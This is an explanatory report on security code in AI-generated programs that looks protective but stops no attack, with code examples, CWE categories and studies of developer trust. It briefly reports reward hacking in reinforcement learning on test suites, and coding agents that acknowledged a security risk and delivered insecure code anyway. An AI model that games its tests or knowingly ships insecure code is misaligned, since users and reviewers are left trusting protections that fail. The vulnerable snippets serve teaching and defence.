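# Ineffective security checks in AI-generated code

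## Background: protective code and how generated code is checked

Language models write a growing share of new software, and the programs they write include security code: functions that encrypt secrets, clean up user input or check who has logged in. Some of that code runs without error and stops no attack. Two lines of Python are enough for an example:

```python
def encrypt(text):
    return base64.b64encode(text.encode())
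```

This function produces base64, a format that rewrites data in an alphabet of 64 printable characters so that it can travel through systems that accept only text. Base64 uses no key, so anyone can recover the original with one call to a standard library. Real encryption uses a key, and nobody can feasibly recover the original without it. The function still appears to work in a demo, because a secret saved with `encrypt` looks scrambled in the database and a matching `decrypt` restores it. But a thief who copies the database can read every secret in it. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) describes a function of this kind in a real application, where it handled users' access tokens.

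`encrypt` is a *protective call*, meaning a piece of code whose name, location or comment marks it as a defence against an attack. It is also an *ineffective protection*, because it is present but does not stop the attack. If the program had stored the secret as plain text without any such function, the fault would be a *missing protection*. A thief gets the same data in both cases, but the call to `encrypt` makes the problem look already solved to anyone reading the code.

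### Sources, sinks and the code between them

Many attacks work by getting a program to treat data as instructions. Mozilla's *Input validation* describes how a website can accept malicious input and inadvertently execute it as code or as a command. For example, a shop's website might let visitors post reviews. The point where this untrusted text enters the program is a *source*. The program then writes the review into a web page. Browsers run scripts they find in pages, so writing to the page is a *sink*, an operation that is dangerous if untrusted data reaches it. If an attacker's review contains a script that runs in other visitors' browsers, the attack is called cross-site scripting. Database queries are also sinks, because text inserted into a query can change what the query does (SQL injection), and so are commands that a program passes to the operating system.

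A *sanitizer* is a function meant to make untrusted data safe for one particular use. For the review, it would replace the characters that a browser reads as markup with harmless equivalents. HTML and SQL give special meaning to different characters, so a function that makes text safe for a page may leave it dangerous in a query. CodeQL, the analysis engine behind GitHub's code scanning, accounts for this by having developers mark a function as a sanitizer for a specific type of vulnerability, according to GitHub's *CodeQL now supports sanitizers and validators in models-as-data* (2026).

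*Validation* checks whether data meets a condition, such as being a date or an image file, without changing the data. GitHub draws the same distinction by what the function returns, with a sanitizer returning cleaned output and a validator returning true or false. A validator protects the program only if the program acts on that result.

Other protective code deals with users and their rights. *Authentication* establishes who a user is, and *authorization* decides what that user may do. The *Authorization Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on web security, illustrates the difference with a bank that includes the account number in the web address for a list of transactions. A customer who has logged in properly could change the number and see another account's transactions, unless the program checks that this customer may see that account. Checks can also break,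 for instance when the server that stores permissions does not answer. A program that then lets the request through *fails open*. OWASP advises developers to deny access by default.

### How researchers classify the faults

Studies of generated code use two lists to count faults. The more detailed one is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a community project hosted by the American research organisation MITRE. MITRE's *About CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. A weakness is thus a type of mistake, and a vulnerability is an instance of it that an attacker can exploit in an actual product. Version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, contains 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Papers refer to each weakness by its number, such as CWE-89 for SQL injection.

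The CWE sometimes lists missing and faulty protections as separate weaknesses. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), for example, ranks missing authorization (CWE-862) fourth and incorrect authorization (CWE-863) seventeenth. Other entries cover both, such as SQL injection (CWE-89), which includes unprotected queries and queries that passed through a faulty sanitizer.

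The other list, the OWASP Top 10, is much coarser. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) sorts 248 CWEs into ten categories, with 40 under Broken Access Control. Failing open falls under Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions, a category new in 2025. These broad categories suit training and awareness, as OWASP intends, but they make ineffective protections hard to count. Deng and colleagues sort their findings by OWASP category. They describe Broken Access Control as missing or incomplete authorization checks, and Authentication Failures as missing or ineffective identity and session checks. A total for either category therefore combines programs that have no check with programs whose check does not work, and separating them requires going back to the code.

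### How models come to write whole programs

The first widely used coding assistants completed a line or a function for a programmer who was looking at the screen. An *agentic coding tool* plans, edits files, runs commands and repeats these steps until it has finished the task. These tools make possible *vibe coding*, in which a person builds an application by describing it to an AI tool and reads little or none of the code. Deng and colleagues contrast it with AI-assisted programming, where developers remain responsible for the design, the implementation and the review.

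They searched GitHub for traces of two AI tools, Claude Code and Lovable, and kept 9,041 applications in which an AI tool had made the first commit (a saved set of changes), at least 90% of all commits, and at least 90% of the lines of code. The median application had 8,254 lines and went from first to last commit in a little over eight days. About 11% were live on the public internet. Lovable reported more than eight million users in early 2026, and over 100,000 new applications a day.

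Deng and colleagues infer from this pace that people seldom review the code before release. That is plausible, but commit records don't show whether anyone read the code. A reviewer who knows what base64 is could catch the fault in the `encrypt` function above, but a vibe coder may look only at the running application, where the fault isn't visible.

### Three ways to judge generated code

A *functional test* runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected one. *SPLASH* (2026), a paper on detecting insecure generated code, describes functional testing as the standard practice, with developers treating a program that passes its test suite as ready to deploy. But a functional test covers only the behaviour that its author thought to specify, which is mostly what honest users need. For example, the obvious test for `encrypt` is to encrypt a string, decrypt it and check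 that the string has survived, and a function that only Base64-encodes the string passes this test.

*When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) shows that programs can pass their tests and still be unsafe. In one experiment, language models wrote network protocol programs, including some that reassembled messages from fragments. Three programs by the model Kimi-2.6 passed every public test, yet 22 of the 25 attacks that gave a clear result succeeded against them. The programs sorted and joined the fragments but never checked whether they overlapped, although the protocol note listed a rule about overlaps. Under another experimental condition, the same model wrote an explicit overlap check, and only 2 of 27 attacks succeeded. The public tests did not distinguish between these programs because they checked for correct reassembly and never required a program to reject anything. Strictly, the protection in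 this case was missing rather than ineffective, but the tests would also have failed to detect an overlap check that did nothing.

*Static analysis* examines code without running it and checks for patterns that the tool's rules describe as dangerous. One important form, *taint tracking*, follows untrusted data from sources to sinks and reports paths on which it recognizes no sanitizer. Static analysis can cover every line of a large program, including parts that no test runs, but it cannot establish that the program works. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) gives examples of generated code that passes CodeQL but fails its functional tests. In one, an automatic repair system called PromSec removed the possible vulnerabilities by simplifying the program, which crashed when it ran.

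A static analyser relies on its rules to identify protective code. In Semgrep's analysis tool, whoever writes a rule supplies a pattern for sanitizers, and the tool treats anything that matches the pattern as sanitized, whether or not the matching function cleans anything. A rule that searches for outdated ciphers can also miss the `encrypt` example, because that function calls no cipher for the rule to match.

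An *exploit test* runs a known attack against the program and checks whether it succeeds. This is the most direct evidence of the three, because what ultimately matters is whether attacks succeed, but its coverage is limited. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) counted between one and four security tests per task in BaxBench, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) for server programs, and 13 types of weakness in the whole benchmark. That is few, even though many of the 956 weaknesses in the CWE could never occur in a web server. An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to security, such as a program that does not start, so researchers need functional tests as well. Sometimes no attack takes place. In two tasks of another benchmark, DualGauge, the code did not run, and the judge marked every security test as passed after only reading the code.

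A successful exploit test proves that a program lacks a working defence, but it cannot distinguish a missing defence from a broken one. Telling them apart requires searching the code for the protective call. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* also searched 84 generated files for security controls that no benchmark test covers, and warned that such a search shows only that a control is present. Finding an ineffective protection therefore requires evidence both that the call is there and that the attack still works.

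### Reinforcement learning on test suites

Functional tests are also used to train models to program. In *reinforcement learning (RL) on test suites*, a model writes a program for a task, and the program receives a reward if it passes the task's tests. Training then makes the model more likely to write programs like the rewarded ones, and this repeats over a great many tasks. Much of the appeal is that nobody has to read the programs. But the reward reflects only what the tests measure, so if no test attacks the program, a working sanitizer and a useless one receive the same reward, other things being equal. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model scores well on the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Whether ineffective protections arise in this way depends on how the reward treats them. *When Talk Isn't Code* reports a related effect within single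 tasks, where an agent repairing a program until it passes its tests can introduce a new weakness in the code it repairs. This is suggestive, but it concerns a finished model working on one program rather than a model in training.

### The phrase "security theater"

Protection that only looks like protection is called "security theater", a term the security specialist Bruce Schneier coined in *Beyond Fear* (2003). *Security Theater*, a page on the history of the phrase, quotes his description of countermeasures that "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality". Schneier had physical security in mind, especially the measures that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) cites guards who look at photo IDs in office lobbies, though nobody has explained what this prevents, and National Guard troops who stood in American airports with no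 bullets in their guns.

The `encrypt` function resembles the unloaded gun, and similar conditions favour security theater in both cases. In an extract on Schneier's blog, under *Entries Tagged "security theater"*, John Kelsey and Schneier trace it to unequal information, because cosmetic measures can reassure people who do not understand security. A vibe coder with no security training is in that position. Kelsey and Schneier add that the reassurance is sometimes worth having, as with hospital bracelets that pair newborns with their mothers and calm a fear of very rare kidnappings. Using base64 as encryption has no obvious justification of this kind.

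The comparison to theater fails in one respect, because theater implies intent. In Schneier's examples someone, usually a politician, wants the public to see action, but a program can mislead without anyone intending it. *False Security Confidence in Benign LLM Code Generation* (2026) studies ordinary programming requests with no attacker involved, and attributes misplaced trust to the fact that the code works. Sometimes the model even discloses the fault. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports cases in which a model wrote insecure code and added a comment that it was highly insecure for a real application. Deng and colleagues reran 70 tasks that had originally produced vulnerabilities. The vulnerability came back in 434 of 1,680 runs, and in 90 of those the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway. A warning in a comment is nearly the opposite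 of theater because it reveals the weakness, although only people who open the file will see it. The term "ineffective protection" describes what the code fails to do without implying a motive.

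## When a protective call counts as ineffective

The `encrypt` function is an easy case, because base64 keeps nothing from a thief who has the data. Most protective code is harder to judge. A filter may stop some attacks and miss others, and a sound check may guard one page of a site while the next page stands open. The working definition used here for such cases is a new one and comes from no published source:

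> A protective call is ineffective against a stated attack if that attack succeeds as readily with the call as without it.

"Without it" means that the program continues as though the call had worked. For example, a sanitizer returns its input unchanged, a validator always returns true, or `encrypt` returns the plain text. "As readily" allows for trivial extra effort. A thief who steals a database of base64-encoded values needs only one more library call to decode them, which is too little to count the encoding as a defence. People can reasonably disagree about how much effort is trivial, for example when an old cipher takes an afternoon to break.

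### Why the attack has to be named

Whether a protective call is effective depends on the attack it is meant to stop. A sanitizer for web pages may be useless in a database query. Similarly, if a program encrypts its network connection but accepts any certificate, an eavesdropper can't read the traffic, but an attacker who impersonates the server can read all of it.

The attack used to judge a protective call must be one that the call's name, location or comment indicates it should prevent. Otherwise every check would count as ineffective, because every check fails against some attack it was never meant to stop. A password prompt, for example, does not prevent SQL injection on another page. For `encrypt`, the relevant attack is the theft of stored data. Names like `sanitize` and `validateInput` do not identify a specific attack, so the best guide is the sink that the data reaches next. If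 the output goes into a database query, the attack to test is SQL injection.

### Neighbouring faults

Comparing the attack with and without the call separates ineffective protection from some of its neighbours:

| Kind of call | Attack with the call in place | Attack with the call removed |
|---|---|---|
| Working protection | Fails | Succeeds |
| Partial protection | Succeeds less often, or at real cost | Succeeds |
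| Ineffective protection | Succeeds | Succeeds as readily |
| Redundant check | Fails | Fails |

The table has no row for missing protection because there is no call to remove. MITRE's *Common Terms Cheatsheet* uses "missing" only for behaviour that the developer has not attempted, and this report makes the same distinction.

A redundant check sits behind another check that already stops the attack. Removing the redundant check changes nothing, but it does not count as ineffective under the definition because the attack fails either way. It may still be broken, and nobody would find out until a later change removed the check in front of it.

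Two other related problems differ from ineffective protection in their cause, and comparing attacks will not reveal them. One is a flaw that somebody planted on purpose. It can behave exactly like an honest mistake, so telling the two apart takes evidence about the author. The other is code that follows an insecure instruction. Deng and colleagues describe a project whose instruction file required the agent to protect an API key (a secret that gives access to a paid service) with a Caesar cipher, which only shifts each character along the alphabet. According to the file, this would make the key safe to commit to the code repository. The agent complied, and the protection was ineffective because the instruction was insecure. Deng and colleagues attribute nine of their 1,186 vulnerabilities to insecure instructions and rate all nine as critical or high in severity. They could recognize such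 a case only where the instruction survived in the repository or in a comment, so the true number is probably higher.

### Hard cases

**A filter is ineffective if it stops only some of the inputs it is meant to stop.** In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) asked people to write a Python function that opens files only within one folder. The AI model they supplied often produced code that checked only whether the path began with the folder's name. That check stops a path that openly names another folder, but not a path that starts in the right folder and then leads back out of it, or a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location. They graded a solution as partially secure if it handled one of these two cases and as insecure if it handled neither.

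Under the working definition, the prefix check is effective against one kind of path and ineffective against others. But real attackers choose their own input. If the stated attack is "read a file outside the folder, by any path", the check counts as ineffective, because an attacker can bypass it with a trick that security courses teach. A filter whose gaps take real searching to find would count as partial.

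It makes sense to judge a protective call only against attacks that pass through it. Deng and colleagues found an application in which the agent had put a function called `validateApiKey` in front of a new group of web addresses but left 11 older request handlers without it. They trace 110 vulnerabilities to changes that an agent made in one place and failed to carry through elsewhere. Under this rule, the `validateApiKey` call doesn't count as ineffective, because the flaw is that the older handlers are missing protection. The repair is to add calls for those handlers and leave the existing one unchanged.

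A 2026 record in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, part of a public vulnerability database, is a hard case for this rule. ERB, a template library for the Ruby language, had a guard against running code from objects that an attacker had supplied as stored data. Three other public methods ran the same code without the guard, so an attacker could bypass the protection entirely by using one of them. Counting each method separately gives one working guard and three missing ones, even though the working guard did not stop attackers from running the code. "Missing" is still the better label because it shows what needs repair, but a count that uses it will understate how often a visible guard protects nothing.

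**A login added to an application with no user accounts.** Suppose a unit converter runs in the browser and stores nothing, but has a login page. The login is superfluous rather than ineffective, because there is nothing behind it for an attacker to steal or change. It may even do harm, since the program now collects passwords, which are worth stealing. If the converter later gains private accounts, it will make sense to ask whether the login is effective.

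**A check that only confirms a field is not empty** may or may not count as ineffective, depending almost entirely on how it is labelled. If it is named `requireField`, it is an ordinary convenience that does what its name says. If a comment above it says it prevents injection, the same line is an ineffective protection, because an attacker's text is not empty and will pass. The listing of `validateApiKey` in Deng and colleagues' paper tests only whether a key is present. The listing is clearly shortened (it never passes an approved request on), so the real function may well compare the key with a stored one. If it didn't, it would accept any made-up key.

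### How the official weakness classes divide the cases

The Common Weakness Enumeration has no entry for ineffective protection as such. Several of its classes come close:

| Weakness class | Is a protective call present? | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-862, missing authorization | No | Missing protection |
| CWE-863, incorrect authorization | Yes | Ineffective or partial protection |
| CWE-602, client-side enforcement of server-side security | Yes, in the user's browser | Ineffective against anyone who sends requests straight to the server |
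| CWE-184, incomplete list of disallowed inputs | Yes | Partial, or ineffective if the gap is common knowledge |
| CWE-838, inappropriate encoding for output context | Yes, for the wrong context | Ineffective or partial, depending on which characters the contexts share |
| CWE-636, not failing securely | Yes, until it breaks | Ineffective while the check is broken |
| CWE-693, protection mechanism failure | Either | Any of the above |

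The scheme works best for authorization. MITRE's *CWE-863* covers programs that perform an authorization check incorrectly. Its example is a medical records application that stores each user's role in a cookie, a small piece of data kept by the browser. The programmer assumed that only the program would set the cookie, but an attacker can write it by hand, and the program then never looks up the real role. This check clearly counts as ineffective, and researchers can distinguish it from a missing check by filing it under CWE-863 and a page with no check under CWE-862.

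The distinction between missing and incorrect authorization is not always clear. MITRE places authorization bypass through a user-controlled key (CWE-639) under incorrect authorization, even though the necessary check can be missing entirely. In the textbook case, a bank customer changes the account number in a web address, and the bank's program never checks whether that account belongs to the customer.

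Other weakness classes include both missing and incorrect checks by design. In its cheatsheet, MITRE describes "improper" as a catch-all term for the two, so a count of improper input validation (CWE-20) doesn't show how many programs tried to validate their input.

MITRE's *CWE-693* has the most promising name of the entries but is the least useful for counting. It distinguishes "missing" mechanisms, "insufficient" ones that provide some defence, and "ignored" ones that the developer uses elsewhere in the program but has not applied on some path. Ignored mechanisms match the case of the two routes. None of the three descriptions fits a mechanism that provides no defence, although "insufficient" comes closest. MITRE discourages using CWE-693 to label real vulnerabilities because it is too general, but GCVE still lists 1,389 vulnerabilities under it, compared with 7,847 under CWE-863.

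Used carefully, CWE numbers can give a rough count of authorization checks that are present but wrong. They cannot separate useless checks from partial ones in any class, because they record the type of mistake and not how much the flawed check still hinders an attack. A single flaw can also carry two numbers, as when a program trusts a check in the browser (CWE-602) and so lets an attacker past its authorization (CWE-863). MITRE notes that nobody has studied protection mechanism failures comprehensively, and it suspects that protective code can have different weaknesses from those it is meant to prevent.

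### Whether a useless check is worse than none

An ineffective check gives no more protection than a missing one. People often argue that it is worse, because reviewers who see the call look less closely at the code around it and scanners pass over it for similar reasons, so the flaw survives longer. The argument holds only if ineffective checks are less likely to be discovered than missing ones, which could be measured.

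Noticing the call is the least doubtful step, at least when somebody reads the code. If a vibe-coded application's code goes unread, any reassurance has to come from what appears on the screen, such as a login page, or from the AI tool's description of its work.

The study usually cited for the claim that people then relax is by Perry and colleagues, and appeared as a preprint in 2022 and at a conference in 2023. They analysed 47 participants, 33 with an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model and 14 without. Two-thirds were undergraduates and 15% were professionals. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours for a set of short programming tasks, of which they analysed five. On encryption, 21% of the group with the assistant wrote a secure solution, compared with 43% of the group without it. The corresponding figures were 3% and 21% for signing a message, 12% and 29% for the folder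 task, and 36% and 50% for adding a record to a database. Results on the fifth task, in C, were mixed.

On all five tasks, participants with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the control group rated theirs. When asked whether they had solved the task securely, participants whose encryption was insecure gave an average agreement rating of 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. Some of that encryption was ineffective in the strict sense, since participants with the assistant were significantly more likely to use trivial ciphers such as letter substitution.

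These results are weaker than their reputation suggests. The control group's 43% on encryption represents six people. When Perry and colleagues pooled all the tasks and controlled for experience, the assistant's effect on security had a p-value of 0.056, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The model is also several generations old. Researchers still build on the finding. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), an experiment on 400 generated web applications, relies on it to establish its premise.

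Two newer experiments have not reproduced the gap. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers, most of them freelancers, write the registration, login and link-management code for a small website. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini and a third used the paid version. Among the working solutions, average security scores were 1.81, 2.07 and 2.26 out of 5 respectively, so the AI groups did slightly but not significantly better. The three groups rated the security of their own code almost equally, at 5.23, 5.41 and 5.48, apparently out of 7. People with and without AI were about equally overconfident.

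Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, found much the same among 44 professional developers. Each did two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot and one without, knowing that the researchers would judge security. No solution was fully secure. Yet in 88 self-assessments, developers disagreed only 11 times with the statement that they had solved the task securely, eight times without Copilot and three with it. The difference is in the direction Perry and colleagues would predict, but Mousavi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect. Full security was a demanding standard, since no one's connection code checked that a certificate belonged to the right server. Some of the developers' confidence may therefore reflect real but incomplete work.

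There is better evidence that people read AI-written code less carefully. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 software engineers and watched 14 of them program with Gemini. None of the 14 mentioned security in a first prompt, even those who had just discussed the relevant dangers, and only two caught security problems that the task had not pointed out. One engineer admitted to becoming lazy with AI tools and no longer reading code line by line. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites similar findings by Ji and colleagues that developers skipped critical review and rated generated code as more secure than human code.

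All of this concerns trust in the tool, while the reassurance argument is about trust in a particular line of code. None of these studies gave reviewers the same program once with a useless check and once with no check. One of the two engineers who caught a problem did so by noticing that a check was missing. Gemini had written a profile page that let any user edit any other user's profile, and the engineer saw at once that "there is no check for that". A useless check there might have fooled the same engineer.

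The claim about scanners has firmer support, at least for authorization. MITRE warns that static analysis tools might detect a custom authorization scheme but be unable to determine whether an attacker can bypass it. Tools that probe a running program may never find the pages behind an authorization check, even one that a person could defeat.

A practical objection is that broken code people can see is easier to repair than missing code. The call is already in the right places, and its name shows what it was meant to do. Replacing the body of `encrypt` with real encryption would protect every new secret passed to it, whereas in a program without `encrypt`, someone would have to find each place that stores a secret.

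Mousavi and colleagues reopened 38 of the Copilot conversations and asked Copilot to review the code and improve it according to security best practices. Copilot corrected 13 of the 14 cases in which the program used an outdated version of the encryption protocol or didn't specify one, and the single case in which a certificate check accepted any certificate. It added a missing check on the server's name only 42% of the time. In the harder task, which involved access to a Google account, it neither added nor recommended several missing safeguards.

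The comparison is suggestive at best. The gap may reflect the difficulty of the repairs, since naming a protocol version takes one short edit and checking a server's name takes more. The protocol cases also mix wrong settings with absent ones, and Copilot failed to fix some obvious faults, such as application passwords stored in the application's own files. More importantly, Copilot made its repairs after someone had asked for a security review. If people don't ask for a review because a check is already there, a useless check could last longer than a missing one even if it is easier to fix.

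## Sanitization and validation that do not neutralize input

A sanitizer that works for text on a web page can fail in a database query, and it can also fail elsewhere on the same page. Suppose a site shows each visitor's homepage address on a profile. Escaping, which replaces HTML markup characters, makes the address safe to display as ordinary text. If the program puts the same escaped text into a link, the browser treats it as an address, and some addresses contain a script to run instead of a place to visit. Escaping may not block such an address, because it may contain none of the characters that escaping replaces.

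Whether a sanitizer works can depend on the style of quotation mark around the value. *Hand Sanitizers in the Wild* (Klein, Barber and colleagues) gives the example of `encodeURI`, a built-in JavaScript function that encodes double quotes but not single quotes. It keeps an attacker's text inside an HTML attribute if the programmer wrapped the value in double quotes, but not in single quotes. *DjangoChecker* (Steinhauser and Tůma, 2019) points out that using the wrong sanitizer can have the same consequences as using none, even though the application looks protected.

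### How sanitizers and checks fail

When a program encodes text for the wrong context, each line can look right on its own:

```javascript
const safe = name.replaceAll("<", "&lt;").replaceAll(">", "&gt;");
card.innerHTML = '<img src="photo.png" alt="' + safe + '">';
```

The first line prevents a visitor from adding a new element to the page. The second line puts the text inside a quoted attribute, but neither line removes quotation marks, so an attacker can close the attribute early and add another one that runs a script. Klein and colleagues found this mistake on a live website, with an embedded frame instead of an image.

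Filters that look for a few known bad strings are easier to recognize:

```javascript
const clean = comment.replace("<script>", "");
```

JavaScript's `replace` changes only the first match when it searches for a plain string, so a second tag would survive. Removing every match would still leave other spellings and the many other elements that can run code. One sanitizer in Klein and colleagues' collection removed script, link and image tags, but browsers also accept an obsolete synonym for the image tag. Another deleted the word `alert`, which appears in the standard harmless demonstration of cross-site scripting but which a real attack doesn't need. Deleting text can also join the text on either side into a tag that the filter removes, so order matters when a program applies several filters. *Using Unit Testing to Detect Sanitization Flaws* (2018) lists wrong order and wrong context as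 the two typical problems with sanitizers.

Sometimes the sanitizer is sound and the program ignores what it returns:

```python
sanitize_html(comment)
save(comment)
```

Python strings can't be changed in place, so `sanitize_html` returns a cleaned copy. If the program discards that copy and saves the original, the sanitization has no effect. Validation fails in the same way when the code calls `is_safe_path(path)` without using the result in a condition. A reviewer who only searches for the function's name can miss either mistake, because the call is in the right place.

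A check can also run too early, before the program has decoded the data:

```python
if ".." in path:
    abort(400)
open(os.path.join(FOLDER, unquote(path)))
```

The two dots are the usual notation for a parent folder, and the check is there to stop *path traversal*, in which a visitor names a file outside the permitted folder. But `unquote` turns coded characters back into ordinary ones after the check has looked, so the program tests one string and opens another. The remedy is to decode first, let the operating system work out the full path, and then test where that path ends up:

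```python
full = (FOLDER / unquote(path)).resolve()
if not full.is_relative_to(FOLDER):
    abort(400)
```

This assumes that `FOLDER` is itself a fully resolved path. *SecPI* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models to think about security unprompted, compares QwQ 32B's output before and after such training. Before training, the model's code joined the folder and the file name without any check, and its written reasoning dealt only with memory management. After training, its reasoning included the fact that even a name without slashes can point to the parent folder, and its code resolved both paths before comparing them.

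Many checks test the wrong property altogether:

```python
if name.endswith(".pdf"):
    return open(os.path.join("reports", name), "rb").read()
```

Checking the ending of a file name doesn't establish which folder the rest of the name leads to or what the file contains. Current models make a similar mistake with HTTP headers, the lines of information that a server sends ahead of a page. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) had 32 models complete 119 short functions, 100 times each, and ran an exploit test on every result. The prompts did not mention security. In the header task, the insecure programs that the researchers inspected carefully checked the value's type but then sent it without removing line breaks, which let an attacker add headers or rewrite the page. For nearly all models, nearly all working solutions had this weakness. GPT-5 did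 best, with more than half of its working solutions secure, but its successor kept only part of that improvement. As with the check for an empty field, whether this counts as an ineffective protection or a missing one depends on how the type check is labeled.

The plainest failure is a sanitizer that does nothing:

```python
def sanitize_html(text):
    # TODO: remove dangerous tags
    return text
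```

Under the working definition, this function is ineffective against every attack. Documented cases of models leaving such stubs behind are hard to find, though it could plausibly happen. The closest case in Deng and colleagues' collection is the `encrypt` function that only re-encodes its input. They also trace 50 vulnerabilities to tasks marked in the code as temporary or unfinished, but these were concentrated in login and permission code.

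### An upload handler, line by line

Real handlers usually combine several checks, some of which work. Suppose customers of a small firm upload invoices as PDF files, and staff open them later. The program uses Flask, a popular framework for writing websites in Python:

```python
def upload():
    file = request.files["document"]
    name = secure_filename(file.filename)
    if name.rsplit(".", 1)[-1].lower() != "pdf":
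        abort(400)
    file.save(os.path.join("uploads", name))
```

`secure_filename` comes from Werkzeug, the library Flask is built on. According to its documentation, *werkzeug.secure_filename*, the function returns a name that a program can safely join to a folder path, and on Windows it also avoids the names of special devices. The next line rejects the name unless the text after its last dot is `pdf`. This check correctly comes after the cleaning, because the program saves the file under the cleaned name.

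| Threat | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a file outside the upload folder | Stopped | The cleaned name contains no folders |
| Planting a script that the server will run | Stopped, if the server goes by the last extension | The name has to end in `pdf` |
| Storing something that is not a PDF | Remains | The handler never looks inside the file |
| Sending a real PDF that exploits a flaw in the viewer | Remains | Same reason |
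| Replacing another customer's invoice | Remains | The uploader chooses the name |
| Filling the disk | Remains | The handler sets no size limit |
| Uploading without permission | Remains | The handler does not ask who is uploading |

Customers can overwrite each other's files by accident. `secure_filename` keeps only ASCII characters, roughly those on an American keyboard, and strips dots from the ends of a name. A file named in Chinese characters followed by `.pdf` therefore becomes `pdf`, which passes the check because the code treats the whole name as the extension when it finds no dot. Each invoice named this way overwrites the previous one. According to Werkzeug's documentation, the programmer is responsible for making names unique.

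By the working definition, the extension check is effective against planting a script but not against storing some other kind of file, because an attacker can quickly rename the file to pass the check. The name cleaning is effective against path traversal. A simple yes or no to whether this handler "validates uploads" would therefore be misleading.

Most of the gaps have standard fixes. OWASP's *File Upload Cheat Sheet* recommends replacing the user's file name with one that the application generates, which would end the overwriting and make `secure_filename` unnecessary here. It also warns against trusting the Content-Type header, a label that the sender attaches to a file. The British Department for Education's *Handling files* calls for a size limit, a storage limit per user, and a check of both the extension and the content. Many programs check content by looking for the few bytes that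 every file of a given type starts with, but *File upload*, a security cheat sheet, describes this method as easy to bypass and unsuitable as the only check. It is therefore safer to assume that a bad file will get in and to limit what it can do. The OWASP verification standard, in a copy hosted by G5 Cybersecurity, requires that browsers never execute an uploaded file as a page or script when they request it directly.

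### Protection that does not rely on a filter

Every filter above depends on its author having thought of everything. Some protections avoid this by keeping data and instructions apart from the start. The best known is the parameterized query:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", (name,))
```

The question mark is a placeholder for a value, which the program passes to the database separately. The database treats that value only as data, so no combination of characters in `name` can change what the query does. Programmers therefore do not need to maintain a complete list of dangerous characters. A placeholder cannot stand for the name of a table or column, however, so if users may choose which column to sort by, the program should pick the column from a fixed list.

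A similar option for file access is Werkzeug's `send_from_directory`, which serves a file only from within a given folder. Pallets, the organisation that maintains the library, documents it as a secure way to do so. *Security of LLM-generated Code* includes two answers to one request for a page that displays images. Google's Gemini inserted the visitor's text into a path, while IBM's watsonx called `send_from_directory` in a two-line function that needed no check of its own.

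Templates that escape automatically are a weaker case. Django, another Python web framework, HTML-escapes every variable its templates insert, so a programmer cannot forget to do it, but it applies the same escaping everywhere. Steinhauser and Tůma describe a template that places a visitor's search text inside a JavaScript string, which the script then writes into the page as HTML. Django's escaping stops the visitor from breaking out of the string, but JavaScript has its own codes for special characters and decodes them when it reads the string, so markup written in those codes gets past Django's escaping and appears in the browser. The correct template applies an HTML filter and then a JavaScript filter, and the programmer has to name both, because naming either one switches off the automatic escaping. Steinhauser and Tůma found mistakes of this general kind in seven of eight mature Django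 applications.

Safe defaults seem to matter for generated code as well. Santos de Moura and colleagues included a task on reading YAML, a text format for settings and data. Some YAML readers will build arbitrary objects from a file, which can let an attacker run code. In Python, 80% of the working solutions were insecure, because most used an unsafe loader that the prompt had already imported. In JavaScript, where the library's loader is safe by default, none were insecure. The prompt strongly influenced the Python result. *Security of LLM-generated Code* found no unsafe YAML loading in answers from seven older tools, which were given plain descriptions with no imports.

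Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude that models take the shortest path that the language or the prompt offers. Their results on cross-site scripting fit this. Escaping was rarest in C, where the model has to write its own escaping function, and more common in Python and Go, where it takes one call.

### What the comparison of seven tools found

*Security of LLM-generated Code*, by Morkonda, Selim and Assal of Carleton University, is one of the few studies to describe which checks generated code contains. They gave 81 programming requests to Claude 3, GPT-4o, Gemini, Perplexity, Phind-70B, CodeWhisperer and watsonx, all from the 2024 generation, and collected 567 Python samples. Each request described a task prone to a particular weakness without naming the weakness. They used CodeQL to search the samples for some weaknesses and GPT-4o for others. The two tools reported a total of 995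 vulnerabilities of 12 types.

Path traversal accounted for 66 of them, and in 79% of these the code did not sanitize outside input sufficiently. That figure combines programs that had no check with programs that had an incomplete one, such as a test of the file extension, so it is not a rate of ineffective protection. Both kinds occurred in answers to a request for a page that stores PDF files, but *Security of LLM-generated Code* doesn't give separate numbers.

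GPT-4o reported 130 cases of unrestricted upload. When the programs did check uploads, they checked only the extension and, in some cases, the file name, much as the invoice handler did. The researchers found no program that handled uploads in an isolated folder with restricted rights to run files. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026), which lists the scanner warnings that recur for each feature of generated applications, also lists path injection under both uploading and downloading.

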